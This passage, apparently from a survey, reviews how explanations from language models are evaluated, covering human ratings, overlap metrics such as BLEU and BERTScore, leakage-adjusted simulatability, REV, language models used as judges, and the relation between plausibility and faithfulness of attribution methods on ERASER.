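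Evaluations of plain-language explanations also need a rule for wrong answers. Kayser and colleagues collect ratings only where the model was right, then multiply the average rating by the model's accuracy. On one dataset, their best model scored 71.5 for its explanations and 80.5 for accuracy, which gives 57.6 overall. Wiegreffe and colleagues instead give GPT-3 the correct answer and ask it to explain that answer, because raters in their pilot studies found it hard to judge an explanation fairly when they disagreed with the answer. This makes the comparison with human writers cleaner, since they also knew the answer. It also means that some explanations support answers GPT-3 would not have chosen, though it explained those about as well as the others.

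### Comparing the text with a human-written one

Ratings are slow and expensive, so researchers often score an explanation by its similarity to a human-written one, called the reference. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, counts shared sequences of words:

BLEU = brevity penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of the explanation's words that also occur in the reference, p₂ is the share of its two-word sequences that do, and so on. The brevity penalty lowers the score of an explanation that is shorter than the reference. ROUGE counts the same kind of overlap but also measures how much of the reference the explanation covers.

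In another pair from Wiegreffe and colleagues, the first sentence describes a man with an oven mitt who is about to cook meat in a kitchen, and the second says that he is cooking something to eat. The e-SNLI annotator wrote "Meat is cooked in a kitchen, and is a food that you eat", then added that using an oven mitt "implies you're about to cook with hot utensils". GPT-3 wrote "Cooking is usually done to prepare food to eat." Two of three raters preferred GPT-3's version.

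Suppose a third explanation reads "Meat is not a food that you eat." It is false and supports the wrong label. With the annotator's 25 words as the reference, and ignoring punctuation, the scores are:

| Explanation | Words shared | Two-word sequences shared | BLEU | ROUGE-1 (single words) | ROUGE-2 (two-word sequences) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's | 4 of 9 | 0 of 8 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
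| The false one | 7 of 8 | 5 of 7 | 0.07 | 0.42 | 0.32 |

The explanation that raters liked better than the reference gets a BLEU of zero, and the false one beats it on every measure.

Two newer scores compare meanings rather than exact words. BERTScore represents each word as a list of numbers that depends on its context, and matches each word in one text with the most similar word in the other, so "cooking" would get credit for resembling "cooked". BLEURT is a version of BERT trained to judge similarity between sentences, partly on randomly altered Wikipedia sentences.

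Scoring an explanation by its similarity to a reference works poorly when the two give different but valid reasons. Kayser and colleagues use the example question "Is the girl happy?" One person might answer yes because she has a big smile, another because her team has just scored. Both are good explanations, but if one were the reference, even a perfect measure of similarity in meaning would rate the other low.

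### Do these scores follow people's ratings?

Clinciu, Eshghi and Hastie (2021), in *A Study of Automatic Metrics for the Evaluation of Natural Language Explanations*, had people explain three diagrams of causes and effects, including one in which either a burglar or an earthquake can set off an alarm. Other people rated how informative and clear the explanations were on a scale from 1 to 7. Explanations with top marks for both served as references for the automatic metrics.

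Kayser and colleagues ran a much larger comparison with 3,566 explanations from four models. The table gives rank correlations between the automatic scores and people's ratings in both studies. The last three columns show results for each dataset in *e-ViL*.

| Score | Diagrams: informative | Diagrams: clear | Images: all | VQA-X | e-SNLI-VE | VCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 (single words) | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
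| BLEU-4 (up to four words) | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| METEOR | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| BERTScore | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| BLEURT | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.13 |

BERTScore is the safest choice, though still not a good one. METEOR, another word-matching score, comes last for informativeness in the first study and close to the top in the second. All the scores do best on VQA-X, whose explanations often simply describe the picture, and almost fail on VCR, where people speculate about what film characters will do and why. A single reference explanation becomes less useful as the number of ways to explain an answer grows.

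Disagreement between raters accounts for only part of this. Clinciu and colleagues report an alpha of 0.38 for informativeness. If that is roughly the reliability of one rating, a perfect metric could reach a correlation of about 0.80 with the average of three raters, and BLEURT reaches about half that. The study also dropped explanations on which raters were split, which probably raised the correlations.

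Automatic metrics can score a bad explanation above a good one, as two explanations of the same diagram show. The diagram connects a harvest and a subsidy to the cost of a product, and the cost to whether anyone buys it. One person explained this well and got 7 for both informativeness and clarity. Another wrote "The harvest and subsidy contribute to the cost, cost then buys??" and got 2 for informativeness and 1.5 for clarity. The bad explanation has the higher BLEU-1 (0.28 against 0.18) and ROUGE-1 (0.36 against 0.25), and BERTScore gives both 0.20. Only BLEURT gives the good one a clearly higher score, 0.51 against 0.30.

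In *Chain of Explanation* (2022), which generates explanations of why a post is hateful, BERTScore and BLEURT agreed with human ratings more closely than word-overlap metrics did. *Explanation Regeneration via Information Bottleneck* (2022) found that BLEU and BERTScore agreed well with human ratings of grammar, but not with ratings of whether explanations were sufficient or concise.

These are correlations for single explanations. Averages over hundreds of texts are less noisy, so a weakly correlated score may still show that one model is much worse than another. Kayser and colleagues used a mixture of these scores to choose training settings, because asking people about every candidate would have cost too much. They used human raters to compare the finished models.

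### When people prefer the model's text

Reference-based scores rest on the assumption that the human text is better. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested this with 250 examples from each dataset, asking three people per example to choose between GPT-3's explanation and the crowdworker's. The researchers first prompted GPT-3 with examples containing explanations from the datasets, then with better explanations they wrote themselves. Finally, they had GPT-3 produce five explanations each time and used a second model, trained on people's judgments of acceptability, to pick one.

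| Dataset | Dataset's explanations in the prompt: crowd / GPT-3 | Researchers' explanations in the prompt: crowd / GPT-3 | Best of five: crowd / GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | 20% / 45% | 7% / 79% | 3% / 94% |
| ECQA | 53% / 34% | 45% / 46% | 20% / 70% |
| e-SNLI | 64% / 25% | 50% / 41% | 50% / 43% |

The remaining votes were ties. Beating CoS-E means little because, in the version that Wiegreffe and colleagues used, many explanations are ungrammatical and some repeat a stock phrase about rivers flowing through valleys, whatever the question. ECQA is a fairer comparison, and there the result went from a clear loss to a clear win without any change to GPT-3.

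In that last ECQA result, raters barely agreed on which questions GPT-3 had explained better (alpha = 0.05), but the 70% preference for its text is still meaningful. If every rater had a 70% chance of choosing GPT-3's text on every question, alpha would be close to zero even though the preference was real.

Raters still found many faults in GPT-3's explanations. Before the selection step, all three raters accepted only 46% of its explanations for the commonsense questions and 32% for the sentence pairs. On a scale from −1 (no) to 1 (yes), GPT-3's explanations averaged 0.1 for adding new information on both tasks, compared with 0.6 for ECQA and 0.2 for e-SNLI. They also supported the label less well than the explanations in either dataset. Their strengths were grammar, truth on the commonsense questions, and statements that hold in general.

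Those strengths may have greatly influenced which explanations were judged acceptable. Raters' acceptability judgments correlated at 0.31 with grammar, 0.22 with support for the label and 0.05 with new information. Even without the question, the selection model picked an acceptable explanation 47% of the time on the commonsense data, compared with 60% when it saw the question and 31% for a random pick.

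In Brassard and colleagues' *ACORN* ratings, by contrast, new information was the best predictor of the overall score. They asked for an overall rating from 1 to 5, while Wiegreffe and colleagues asked whether the explanation was acceptable. A true, well-formed sentence that says very little could easily be judged acceptable but get a low overall rating.

In 2021, the human text was still a reasonable, if imperfect, reference for e-SNLI, but clearly not for CoS-E. GPT-3 and the GPT-3.5 model in *ACORN* are now far behind current models, so human-written references have probably become less suitable since then, though we can't tell from these figures by how much.

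Some newer work evaluates explanations without comparing them to human-written ones. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, 12 people ranked three model-written explanations for each of 40 factual claims. They judged how much each explanation would help someone check the claim, whether it covered everything important, whether it included anything irrelevant or repetitive, and whether it was consistent with the input, and they also ranked the explanations overall. Such a study can show which method people prefer, but not whether a person would have explained the claim better. Researchers also give questions like these to language models instead of people.

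### Scores that need no reference

Some methods score an explanation without comparing it with another text. *Tell Me Why* (2024), a study of fact-checking in public health, uses models trained on natural language inference for this, because ROUGE depends on exact matches. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) proposes seven scores for how much an explanation reads like a connected account of causes rather than a list of facts. The paper didn't check these scores against large-scale human ratings, so it is unclear whether readers would find the higher-scoring explanations more convincing.

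*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) starts from a different idea, that a good explanation should help an observer predict a model's output. How well an observer can do this is called the model's simulatability. The observer, or simulator, is usually another language model, because people would be too slow.

The obvious measure would be how much more often the simulator is right when it sees the explanation. But if the explanation is "The answer is refrigerator", the simulator only has to copy the last word. It would be right every time, though nobody would have learned why the model chose that answer. Hase and colleagues call this leakage, and correct for it as follows:

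1. Train the simulator to predict the model's outputs from inputs and explanations, hiding one or the other at random so that it learns to use both.
2. For each example, check whether it predicts the output correctly from the input and explanation together, from the input alone and from the explanation alone.
3. If the explanation alone is enough, count it as leaking.
4. Within the leaking and non-leaking groups separately, subtract the simulator's accuracy with the input alone from its accuracy with both.
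5. Average the two results, giving each group equal weight.

Suppose a model writes 100 explanations:

| Group | Explanations | Correct with both | Correct with input alone | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 78 | 62 | +20 points |
| Not leaking | 20 | 8 | 10 | −10 points |

Over all 100 examples, the explanations raise the simulator's accuracy by 14 points. The leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) is only (20 − 10) / 2 = 5, because the explanations that don't give away the answer lower its accuracy by 10 points.

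Hase and colleagues tested four ways of producing explanations on SNLI, the sentence pairs behind e-SNLI, and on CoS-E:

| Source of explanations | SNLI: LAS | SNLI: BLEU | CoS-E: LAS | CoS-E: BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.3 | – | 14.7 | – |
| Explain every possible answer, then choose one | 6.7 | 20.9 | 10.3 | 7.1 |
| Answer, then explain that answer | 4.3 | 19.4 | −1.3 | 5.4 |
| Explain, then answer using the explanation | 0.6 | 20.0 | 3.8 | 7.1 |
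| Answer and explain separately | −15.8 | 19.5 | −7.1 | 6.3 |

BLEU barely distinguishes the methods on SNLI, while LAS ranges over more than 20 points. On CoS-E, two methods have the same BLEU, but one helps the simulator almost three times as much. The small lead over people on SNLI isn't reliable, since the 95% interval around 6.7 extends about 4.5 points either way. Human explanations leak the label about 85% of the time in CoS-E and 97% in e-SNLI, so half of the SNLI score can depend on the few explanations that don't leak.

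The researchers checked the simulator by doing its task themselves on 600 examples. Their judgments of leakage correlated with the simulator's at 0.53, but their LAS scores for individual examples correlated at only 0.29. People and models were each better at predicting answers given by their own kind. A high LAS is therefore better evidence that explanations help a language model than that they help a human reader.

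LAS is also a poor indicator of plausibility. When crowdworkers rated the quality of explanations from 1 to 5, their ratings didn't follow LAS. The best predictor of a rating was whether the explanation leaked the answer. Leaking explanations averaged 2.58 on CoS-E, against 2.44 for the others, and 3.21 against 3.02 on SNLI. Raters therefore slightly favoured leakage, which LAS corrects for.

#### Rewarding new information

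LAS corrects for leakage only partly. An explanation that only repeats the answer goes into the leaking group, but it still earns credit there whenever the simulator couldn't have guessed the answer from the input. In *REV*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022) found that explanations that merge the question and answer into a statement, such as "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator," got quite high LAS scores.

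REV uses such a statement as its baseline. One model predicts the label from the statement alone and another from the statement plus the explanation:

REV = log P(label given statement and explanation) − log P(label given statement)

If the explanation raises the probability from 0.45 to 0.90, REV is 0.69 with natural logarithms. If it adds nothing, REV is 0, and if it points to a different label, REV is negative.

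On 230 ECQA questions, REV ranked four sources of explanations in the same order as crowdworkers, with the human-written ones first. LAS reversed the last two. Four is a small number of sources to rank, but REV also matched people's judgments 80% of the time on whether a GPT-3 explanation supported the correct answer. Human explanations had an average REV of 0.79 in ECQA but only 0.24 in CoS-E, where a model's explanations averaged 0.41.

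e-SNLI's human explanations averaged only 0.08. Chen and colleagues attribute this to explanations that follow a template, like the one about the pickup truck. The baseline may also contribute. For a sentence pair, the baseline statement is that one sentence implies or contradicts the other, which practically names the label. If that statement alone gives the label a probability of 0.93, no explanation can score above 0.07.

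REV doesn't measure whether an explanation is true, and it can give a high score to a well-argued case for a wrong answer. GPT-3 answered 77% of commonsense questions correctly and another model, LaMDA, answered 59%, but LaMDA's explanations had a higher average REV score (0.99) than GPT-3's (0.92). REV needs no human-written reference for the explanation it is scoring, but its two models learn from human-written explanations, so poor ones would make its scores less reliable.

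### Well-rated explanations and useful ones

*Are Human Explanations Always Helpful* proposes judging even human-written explanations by how much they help a model do its task. In *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility*, Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues (2022) asked whether people's ratings of explanations agree with this measure.

They trained two versions of GPT-2, a small predecessor of GPT-3. One learned only to write explanations, and the other learned to choose labels as well. A BERT classifier then received the question together with an explanation and tried to find the answer. Three of the researchers also rated 200 examples from each dataset, answering yes or no to five questions. These are the results for ECQA:

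| | People | Explanations only | Explanations and labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-formed | 60% | 57% | 61% |
| Supports the label | 68% | 51% | 32% |
| Factually correct | 59% | 44% | 33% |
| Valid reasoning | 49% | 29% | 11% |
| New information | 17% | 13% | 21% |
| BERT's accuracy with these explanations | 94.5% | 46.0% | 46.8% |

BERT's accuracy without explanations was 33.8%. Raters found valid reasoning more than twice as often in the explanations from the first GPT-2 model as in those from the second, but the two sets helped BERT equally. The first set also had a higher BERTScore (0.31 against 0.25), so in this case neither BERTScore nor the raters' judgments reflected how much the explanations helped BERT.

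Kunz and colleagues suspect that false statements can contain useful hints. One question asks how an archaeologist felt when he saw artefacts he knew were fake, and one of the wrong options is "painful memories". The first model wrote that painful memories are not a feeling, which is sensible but only reuses words from the question and answer. The second wrote something irrelevant about a person who fears embarrassment. This is useless as an explanation, but it mentions feelings that might help BERT choose a better option. About 64% of the examples in which the second model added new information were factually wrong.

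When BERT's training included only human-written explanations, its accuracy with the models' explanations was 25% and 23%, hardly better than guessing among five options. It reached the figures in the table only after further training on the models' explanations. On e-SNLI, BERT did worse with explanations, scoring about 86.5% with either model's and 89.8% without them.

The paper's title is broader than its results. Human-written explanations were rated the most valid on ECQA and were by far the most useful, so ratings did reflect that difference. Some of the usefulness must come from leakage, though, since ECQA's writers sometimes simply say that an option is not correct, and the accuracy figures don't correct for this. The support for the title comes from comparing two small models whose explanations were mostly bad. A classifier can pick up hints from bad explanations that have little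 to do with the reasoning in them, and ratings might predict usefulness better for models whose explanations are usually sound.

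## Can language models stand in for the human annotators and judges?

A language model can replace the people who mark a reference rationale for each text, as Anna, Ben and Carla did for the film sentence, or the people who rate finished explanations. The appeal is that this costs less. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026), which checks whether written rationales are grounded in an image, reports a cost of about $0.60 per rationale for three human raters and $0.017 for GPT-6 Astra.

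### XAI-Arena

*XAI-Arena* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to rate explanations of models that make predictions from tables of data, such as a phone company's customer records. The explanations came from five methods: SHAP, LIME, DiCE, permutation importance and partial dependence plots. DiCE lists changes to the input that would alter the prediction, permutation importance measures how much worse the model does when one feature is shuffled, and partial dependence plots show how predictions change as a feature varies. GPT-5.4 played a developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user, and scored each explanation from 1 to 7 on eight qualities.

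For comparison, 48 people recruited through Prolific rated explanations of a single customer's case. The main analysis uses four text explanations, two from SHAP and two from DiCE, each rated on eight qualities. The correlation between GPT-5.4's average ratings and people's was 0.69 across the resulting 32 pairs.

This figure reflects differences between questions as well as differences between explanations. Across the full experiment, GPT-5.4 averaged 5.7 for clarity and 2.9 for actionability (how much an explanation helps someone take the right next step). If people also give higher marks for clarity than for actionability, the pooled correlation could be high even if GPT-5.4 couldn't distinguish between explanations.

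For individual qualities, the correlation was 1.00 for simplicity and transparency, 0.80 for faithfulness, 0.39 for clarity and −0.89 for actionability. GPT-5.4 generally rated DiCE highest for actionability, so the negative correlation most likely means that people found SHAP's explanations more actionable. But each correlation comes from only four explanations, and two random rankings of four items match perfectly one time in 24. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues call these results exploratory.

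GPT-5.4's faithfulness ratings are harder to defend. It rated SHAP 2.2 points above LIME, but its ratings for these two methods had almost no relation (−0.13) to a deletion test similar to comprehensiveness. They were much more closely related to stability, which is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. The prompt also names the explanation method and the type of model, so GPT-5.4 may partly be rating their reputations. Jacovi and Goldberg's argument about people also applies to GPT-5.4, because a judge that only reads an explanation can assess only whether it sounds faithful.

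GPT-5.4 rated simplicity 1.84 points higher when prompted to act as a developer than as an end user, and the role explained far more of the variation in simplicity ratings than the explanation method did. Real developers and end users may well differ in this way, but the comparison with human ratings averaged over the roles, so it doesn't test whether GPT-5.4 imitates each role accurately.

The ratings also depended on which model was the judge. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues gave the same 9,988 prompts to Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Small 4. GPT-5.4's ratings of overall interpretability correlated at 0.67 with Claude's but only 0.18 with Mistral's, and the correlation between Claude's and Mistral's ratings was −0.02.

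### Flowers and software bugs

An earlier comparison used a much simpler task. In *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 38 people to decide which of two species an iris belonged to. The participants saw LIME's feature scores, similar flowers from the training data, or no explanation, and then rated the help they received. GPT-4o and a small Mistral model each did the same task 38 times.

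All three kinds of judge rated a real explanation higher than no explanation. But GPT-4o's ratings differed significantly between LIME and the similar-flowers explanation on all five questions, while people's ratings didn't differ significantly on any. A researcher using only GPT-4o would have reported a clear preference that people didn't show.

GPT-4o's apparent certainty came from giving nearly the same ratings in each of its 38 runs. For understandability, the F statistic comparing the three conditions was 5,385 for GPT-4o and 23 for people. On a scale from 1 to 5, an F of 5,385 means that GPT-4o's runs had a standard deviation of at most about 0.2 points within each condition. The runs were much closer to a single repeated opinion than to 38 independent ones, so a significance test that treats them as separate judges will make even a slight preference look decisive.

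Average ratings from people and the two models differed significantly on satisfaction, completeness, usefulness and trust. They didn't differ significantly on understandability for either real explanation, though a sample of 38 people could be too small to detect a modest difference. Whether people had an explanation also affected how accurately they identified the flowers, but it didn't affect GPT-4o's accuracy, so testing GPT-4o instead of people couldn't have shown which explanations help people.

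Porbeck, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity*, tested judges on explanations of why a program fails. Twelve people with a software background labelled 24 explanations, all written by gpt-5-mini, as pass or fail on four criteria. Three models did the same, 12 times per explanation. The table averages over the three:

| Criterion | Passes given by people | Passes given by judges | Judges' labels matching individual people's |
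|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the problem | 91% | 92% | 86% |
| Explains the causal chain clearly | 78% | 93% | 74% |
| Suggests concrete next steps | 90% | 96% | 88% |
| Is brief | 58% | 90% | 58% |

The table does not fully support Porbeck and colleagues' conclusion that the judges are a reliable proxy for people on the first three criteria, though not on brevity. A judge that passed every explanation would match people 91%, 78%, 90% and 58% of the time on the four criteria, at least as often as the three judges did on average. Correcting the published figures for chance gives a Cohen's kappa between about −0.02 and 0.16 for every judge on every criterion.

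The explanations were probably too good to test the judges well. The published consistency figures imply that, on the first three criteria, there was no explanation that most people marked as failing, so the study can't show whether the judges would catch a bad one.

Better evidence for the judges comes from tests in which models used the explanations to fix bugs. With three kinds of debugging information in the prompt, DeepSeek-V3.2 fixed the bug in 89% of attempts with the highest-scoring quarter of its explanations, 34% with the lowest-scoring quarter, and 50% with no explanation. The scores therefore seem to contain information about how useful an explanation is, although they combine the judge's labels with two automatic checks, and some of the gap may exist because easy bugs are easier both to explain and to fix.

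The judges also looked more unanimous than people. The 12 people never all agreed about an explanation's brevity, while each judge gave the same answer all 12 times for 69% of explanations on average. But a judge's 12 answers come from one model, so they measure its consistency rather than a consensus. However, gpt-5-mini was no more unanimous than people about whether an explanation identified the problem or suggested next steps.

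### What can sway a judge

Researchers worry that a model acting as a judge will favour text in its own style. In the debugging study, gpt-5-mini was the strictest of the three judges even though it had written the explanations. This is mildly reassuring, but a strict judge could still be more lenient with its own work than with others'. To find out, researchers would need to have several models write explanations and each model judge all of them.

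A persuasive explanation can also change a judge's view of the answer it supports. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) varied only the explanations for fixed candidate answers, and the judges' decisions shifted by amounts that depended on the judge and dataset. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), model-written arguments for or against an answer changed how plausible both people and models found it. Human ratings are still the right standard for plausibility, but a model judge may be convinced by different things than people are.

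Adding more model judges doesn't necessarily help. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B agreed closely on how trustworthy explanations were (a correlation of 0.86), while Gemma's ratings were unrelated to either's. None of the three models' ratings correlated significantly with human ratings of trustworthiness or coherence. The reported p-values suggest that each comparison used only about 12 data points, too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

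Specialist material also looks difficult for language models. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) compared language model judges with a legal expert on highlighted passages from 30 court documents. Their agreement with the expert was fair at best (a kappa between 0.2 and 0.4), with wide uncertainty, and the models often disagreed with one another about the same document.

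The case for using judges as a first filter is stronger. In the study of images, people accepted 238 of the 247 rationales that GPT-6 Astra accepted, while it rejected 33 that people would have kept. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, a study of interview excerpts. Their judge matched people's broad ranking of five models but misjudged non-literal and nuanced interpretations, so they recommend using it to eliminate weak models rather than to replace human raters.

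### Models that write the reference

Some researchers already use model-written rationales as the reference. Besides its SST-2 rationales, *Learning to Explain* has a model-written set for CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. Two people checked 51 of the rationales in this set. *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (2026) uses explanations that GPT-4o wrote for hateful and propagandistic memes. People rated these explanations at about 4 out of 5.

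But people can accept reasons they wouldn't have given themselves. Someone shown "dull" and "slow" for the film sentence would probably approve, without noticing that they would also have marked "wastes".

A better test compares the model with several people who marked the same texts independently. In the closest studies, annotators marked something other than the reasons for a label. Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, had six models mark factual errors in generated texts, mistakes in translations, and propaganda techniques in news articles. The models' agreement with people was only moderate overall, though it could reach the level found among crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test. But *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), which tested newer models, found that people agreed with one another about translation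 errors significantly more than any model agreed with them, on every measure of span overlap.

Instructions changed how much the models marked, as they had with Chiang and Lee's workers. In tests by Kasner and colleagues, Llama 3.3 marked an average of 2.4 passages per text with the basic prompt, 3.4 without the detailed guidelines and 0.8 when told to reason step by step first. Its F1 score against the researchers' own annotations was 0.20 with the basic prompt, 0.11 without the guidelines and 0.09 with step-by-step reasoning.

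#### Do models reproduce human variation?

In labeling, models seem to have trouble with the same texts as people do. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models with one person at a time, using the other annotators to separate clear texts from ambiguous ones. In the studies with more reliable human coders, average agreement fell from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on ambiguous ones, and the models disagreed more with one another on texts where people disagreed.

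Predicting how annotators will disagree is harder. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, found that models did this worse when they used the kind of reasoning learned from problems with checkable answers. That training rewards finding a single right answer, so it may prepare models poorly for questions that have several. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, describes current methods of simulating different annotators as limited.

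*EVADE* (2025) describes earlier work in which model-written explanations were about as useful as human ones for approximating the spread of people's labels. The model had been given people's labels before it wrote the explanations, so much of the variation came from people.

*LiTEx* had models write several explanations for each e-SNLI pair and compared each one with the most similar of three human explanations. Giving GPT-4o the list of eight reasoning types raised the average similarity in meaning from 0.56 to 0.61, while having it predict highlights first made no difference. But a model whose explanations all resembled the same annotator's could score well on this measure. To test whether a model reproduces the variation among annotators, researchers would also have to check whether it produced something similar to each human explanation.

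#### Models graded against models

A model can explain its answer by listing the important words, and a researcher can score that list against another model's rationale. A high score might mean that both models have learned which words people would mark, or equally that they share tendencies people don't have.

Language models overlap considerably in the sentences they select. In *Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length* (2026), models from two companies selected sentences from documents that many readers had highlighted. Their selections had an average intersection over union (IOU) of 0.455, compared with 0.121 for random selections of the same size. The models were also about twice as good as the best word-counting method at keeping sentences that readers had marked. Some of the agreement between models is therefore shared with people, but the overlap between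 models doesn't measure how much.

The same problem can affect attribution methods. *LIME-LLM* (2026) uses a language model to write the altered copies of a text that LIME needs, and its reference rationales for SST-2 and CoLA also come from a language model. Its plausibility scores would be more convincing if it still outperformed other methods when scored against rationales from people who marked the same sentences without seeing the model's rationales.

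### How to validate a judge

The basic test is whether a model judge agrees with people about as well as people agree with one another on the same items and the same question. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) applies this test to explanations of a network's internal parts. The kappa between its model judges and people was 0.75 for descriptions of what a part does, 0.86 for the accuracy of the task the part is said to perform, and 0.48 for the soundness of the plan to test an explanation. People also agreed less with one another about the plans, so the study uses the judges for the first two questions and treats the third as a rough diagnostic.

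*Judge's Verdict* (2025) calls a language model judge human-like if its average kappa with people is within one standard deviation of the human average, which was 0.80 in its data. This standard is easier to meet when the human annotators' kappas vary more.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a statistical test for replacing people, designed for data in which the same people annotated every item. *AltRA-Test* (2026) extends it to data in which different people annotated different items:

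1. Draw a random sample of items, allowing repeats, and several human annotations for each.
2. Replace one annotation per item with the model's.
3. Compare agreement within the mixed panels with agreement within the all-human panels.
4. Repeat with new samples, and accept the model only if the mixed panels' agreement is not meaningfully lower.

About 100 items are often enough to test a judge, far more than the four explanations, 24 explanations and 30 documents used in the studies above. The agreement measure must correct for chance, and the items should include explanations that people reject and explanations of wrong predictions. Researchers should also repeat the test with reworded prompts, because a judge that passes with only one wording is hard to trust on new material.

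The same procedure could test model-written rationales by replacing one annotator's highlights with the model's. Passing would justify replacing one person on a panel, but not all three with three runs of the same model. Those runs could agree almost perfectly and make the noise ceiling look close to 1, even on texts where Anna, Ben and Carla would each have marked something different.

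## Do the methods that agree best with people also describe the model best?

Sometimes they do, but not reliably enough for a plausibility score to replace a faithfulness score. To test this, researchers have to apply several attribution methods to the same model and texts, score each method on both properties, and compare the two rankings.

Suppose a classifier gives the sentence "A dull, painfully slow film that wastes a very good cast" a probability of 0.95 for "negative". Method A highlights "dull", "slow" and "wastes", and deleting those words lowers the probability to 0.70. Method B highlights "dull", "film" and "cast", and deleting those lowers it to 0.40. Method A agrees better with Anna's rationale, but Method B has the higher comprehensiveness (0.55 against 0.25). Researchers average both scores over hundreds of texts because one sentence is too little evidence to compare the methods.

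Comparisons of differently trained models, such as the one in *Disagreeing Rationales*, can't show whether the methods that agree best with people also describe the model best. Also, two rankings of only three methods can easily match by chance.

### Attention, gradients and LIME on ERASER

DeYoung and colleagues scored attention weights, gradients and LIME on both properties for all seven *ERASER* datasets. Evidence Inference and BoolQ are best left out here, because their texts were too long for BERT and attention's AUPRC on them may be an artefact of tied scores. These are the AUPRC scores for the other five:

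| Dataset | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews | 0.417 | 0.385 | 0.280 | 0.259 |
| MultiRC | 0.244 | 0.224 | 0.208 | 0.186 |
| CoS-E | 0.606 | 0.585 | 0.544 | 0.594 |
| FEVER | 0.235 | 0.232 | 0.291 | 0.244 |
| e-SNLI | 0.395 | 0.416 | 0.513 | 0.357 |

Attention agrees best with people on the first three datasets and LIME on the last two. The faithfulness scores for the same models are below, with comprehensiveness first (higher is better) and sufficiency second (lower is better):

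| Dataset | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews | 0.129 / 0.097 | 0.142 / 0.112 | 0.187 / 0.093 | 0.058 / 0.330 |
| MultiRC | 0.036 / 0.052 | 0.077 / 0.064 | 0.213 / −0.079 | 0.029 / 0.081 |
| CoS-E | 0.080 / 0.217 | 0.124 / 0.226 | 0.223 / 0.143 | 0.072 / 0.224 |
| FEVER | 0.037 / 0.122 | 0.059 / 0.136 | 0.212 / 0.014 | 0.034 / 0.122 |
| e-SNLI | 0.105 / 0.583 | 0.180 / 0.472 | 0.437 / 0.389 | 0.081 / 0.487 |

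LIME is the most faithful method on every dataset, with the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency. It is also the most plausible on FEVER and e-SNLI, but not on the other three datasets, where ranking the methods by comprehensiveness exactly reverses their ranking by AUPRC.

Some of these five results are weaker evidence than others. On CoS-E, random scores have a higher AUPRC than gradients or LIME, and attention beats random scores by only 0.012, so the plausibility ranking there means very little. On MultiRC, the most and least plausible methods differ by only 0.036. On FEVER, attention and gradients both do worse than random.

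The results are clearest on Movie Reviews and e-SNLI, where the models were almost always right and the gaps in AUPRC are large, but the results on these two datasets conflict. On e-SNLI, LIME clearly leads on all three measures. On Movie Reviews, attention's AUPRC is 0.158 above random and LIME's is only 0.021 above, yet LIME has the higher comprehensiveness. This split depends on the choice of measure, since attention and LIME have almost the same sufficiency on Movie Reviews (0.097 and 0.093).

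DeYoung and colleagues note that attention's results fit earlier findings that it can be plausible without being faithful. Comprehensiveness supports this, because gradients score better than attention on all five datasets. Sufficiency doesn't, because the method with the higher AUPRC also has the better sufficiency on all five, though often by a small margin. Shanklin and colleagues proved that comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank different methods first, and here the choice between them determines whether the more plausible method counts as the less faithful one.

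The five datasets give 15 pairs of methods to compare. AUPRC and comprehensiveness favor the same method in 5 pairs, and AUPRC and sufficiency do in 9. Unrelated rankings would match in 7 or 8. So the *ERASER* results don't show that plausible methods tend to be faithful, or that there is a consistent trade-off between plausibility and faithfulness.

### More methods and three kinds of network

Atanasova and colleagues compared six methods on BERT and two older networks, a CNN and an LSTM. Besides LIME and Shapley values, they tested occlusion, which blanks out one token at a time, and three gradient methods. Saliency uses the plain gradient, InputXGradient multiplies the gradient by the input, and guided backpropagation discards negative gradients as it works back through the network.

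A model represents each token by many numbers, and a gradient method scores every one of them. The researcher has to combine these scores into one per token. Averaging lets positive and negative scores cancel out, but the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squares) doesn't. If a token's scores were 3 and −3, the average would be 0 and the L2 norm about 4.2.

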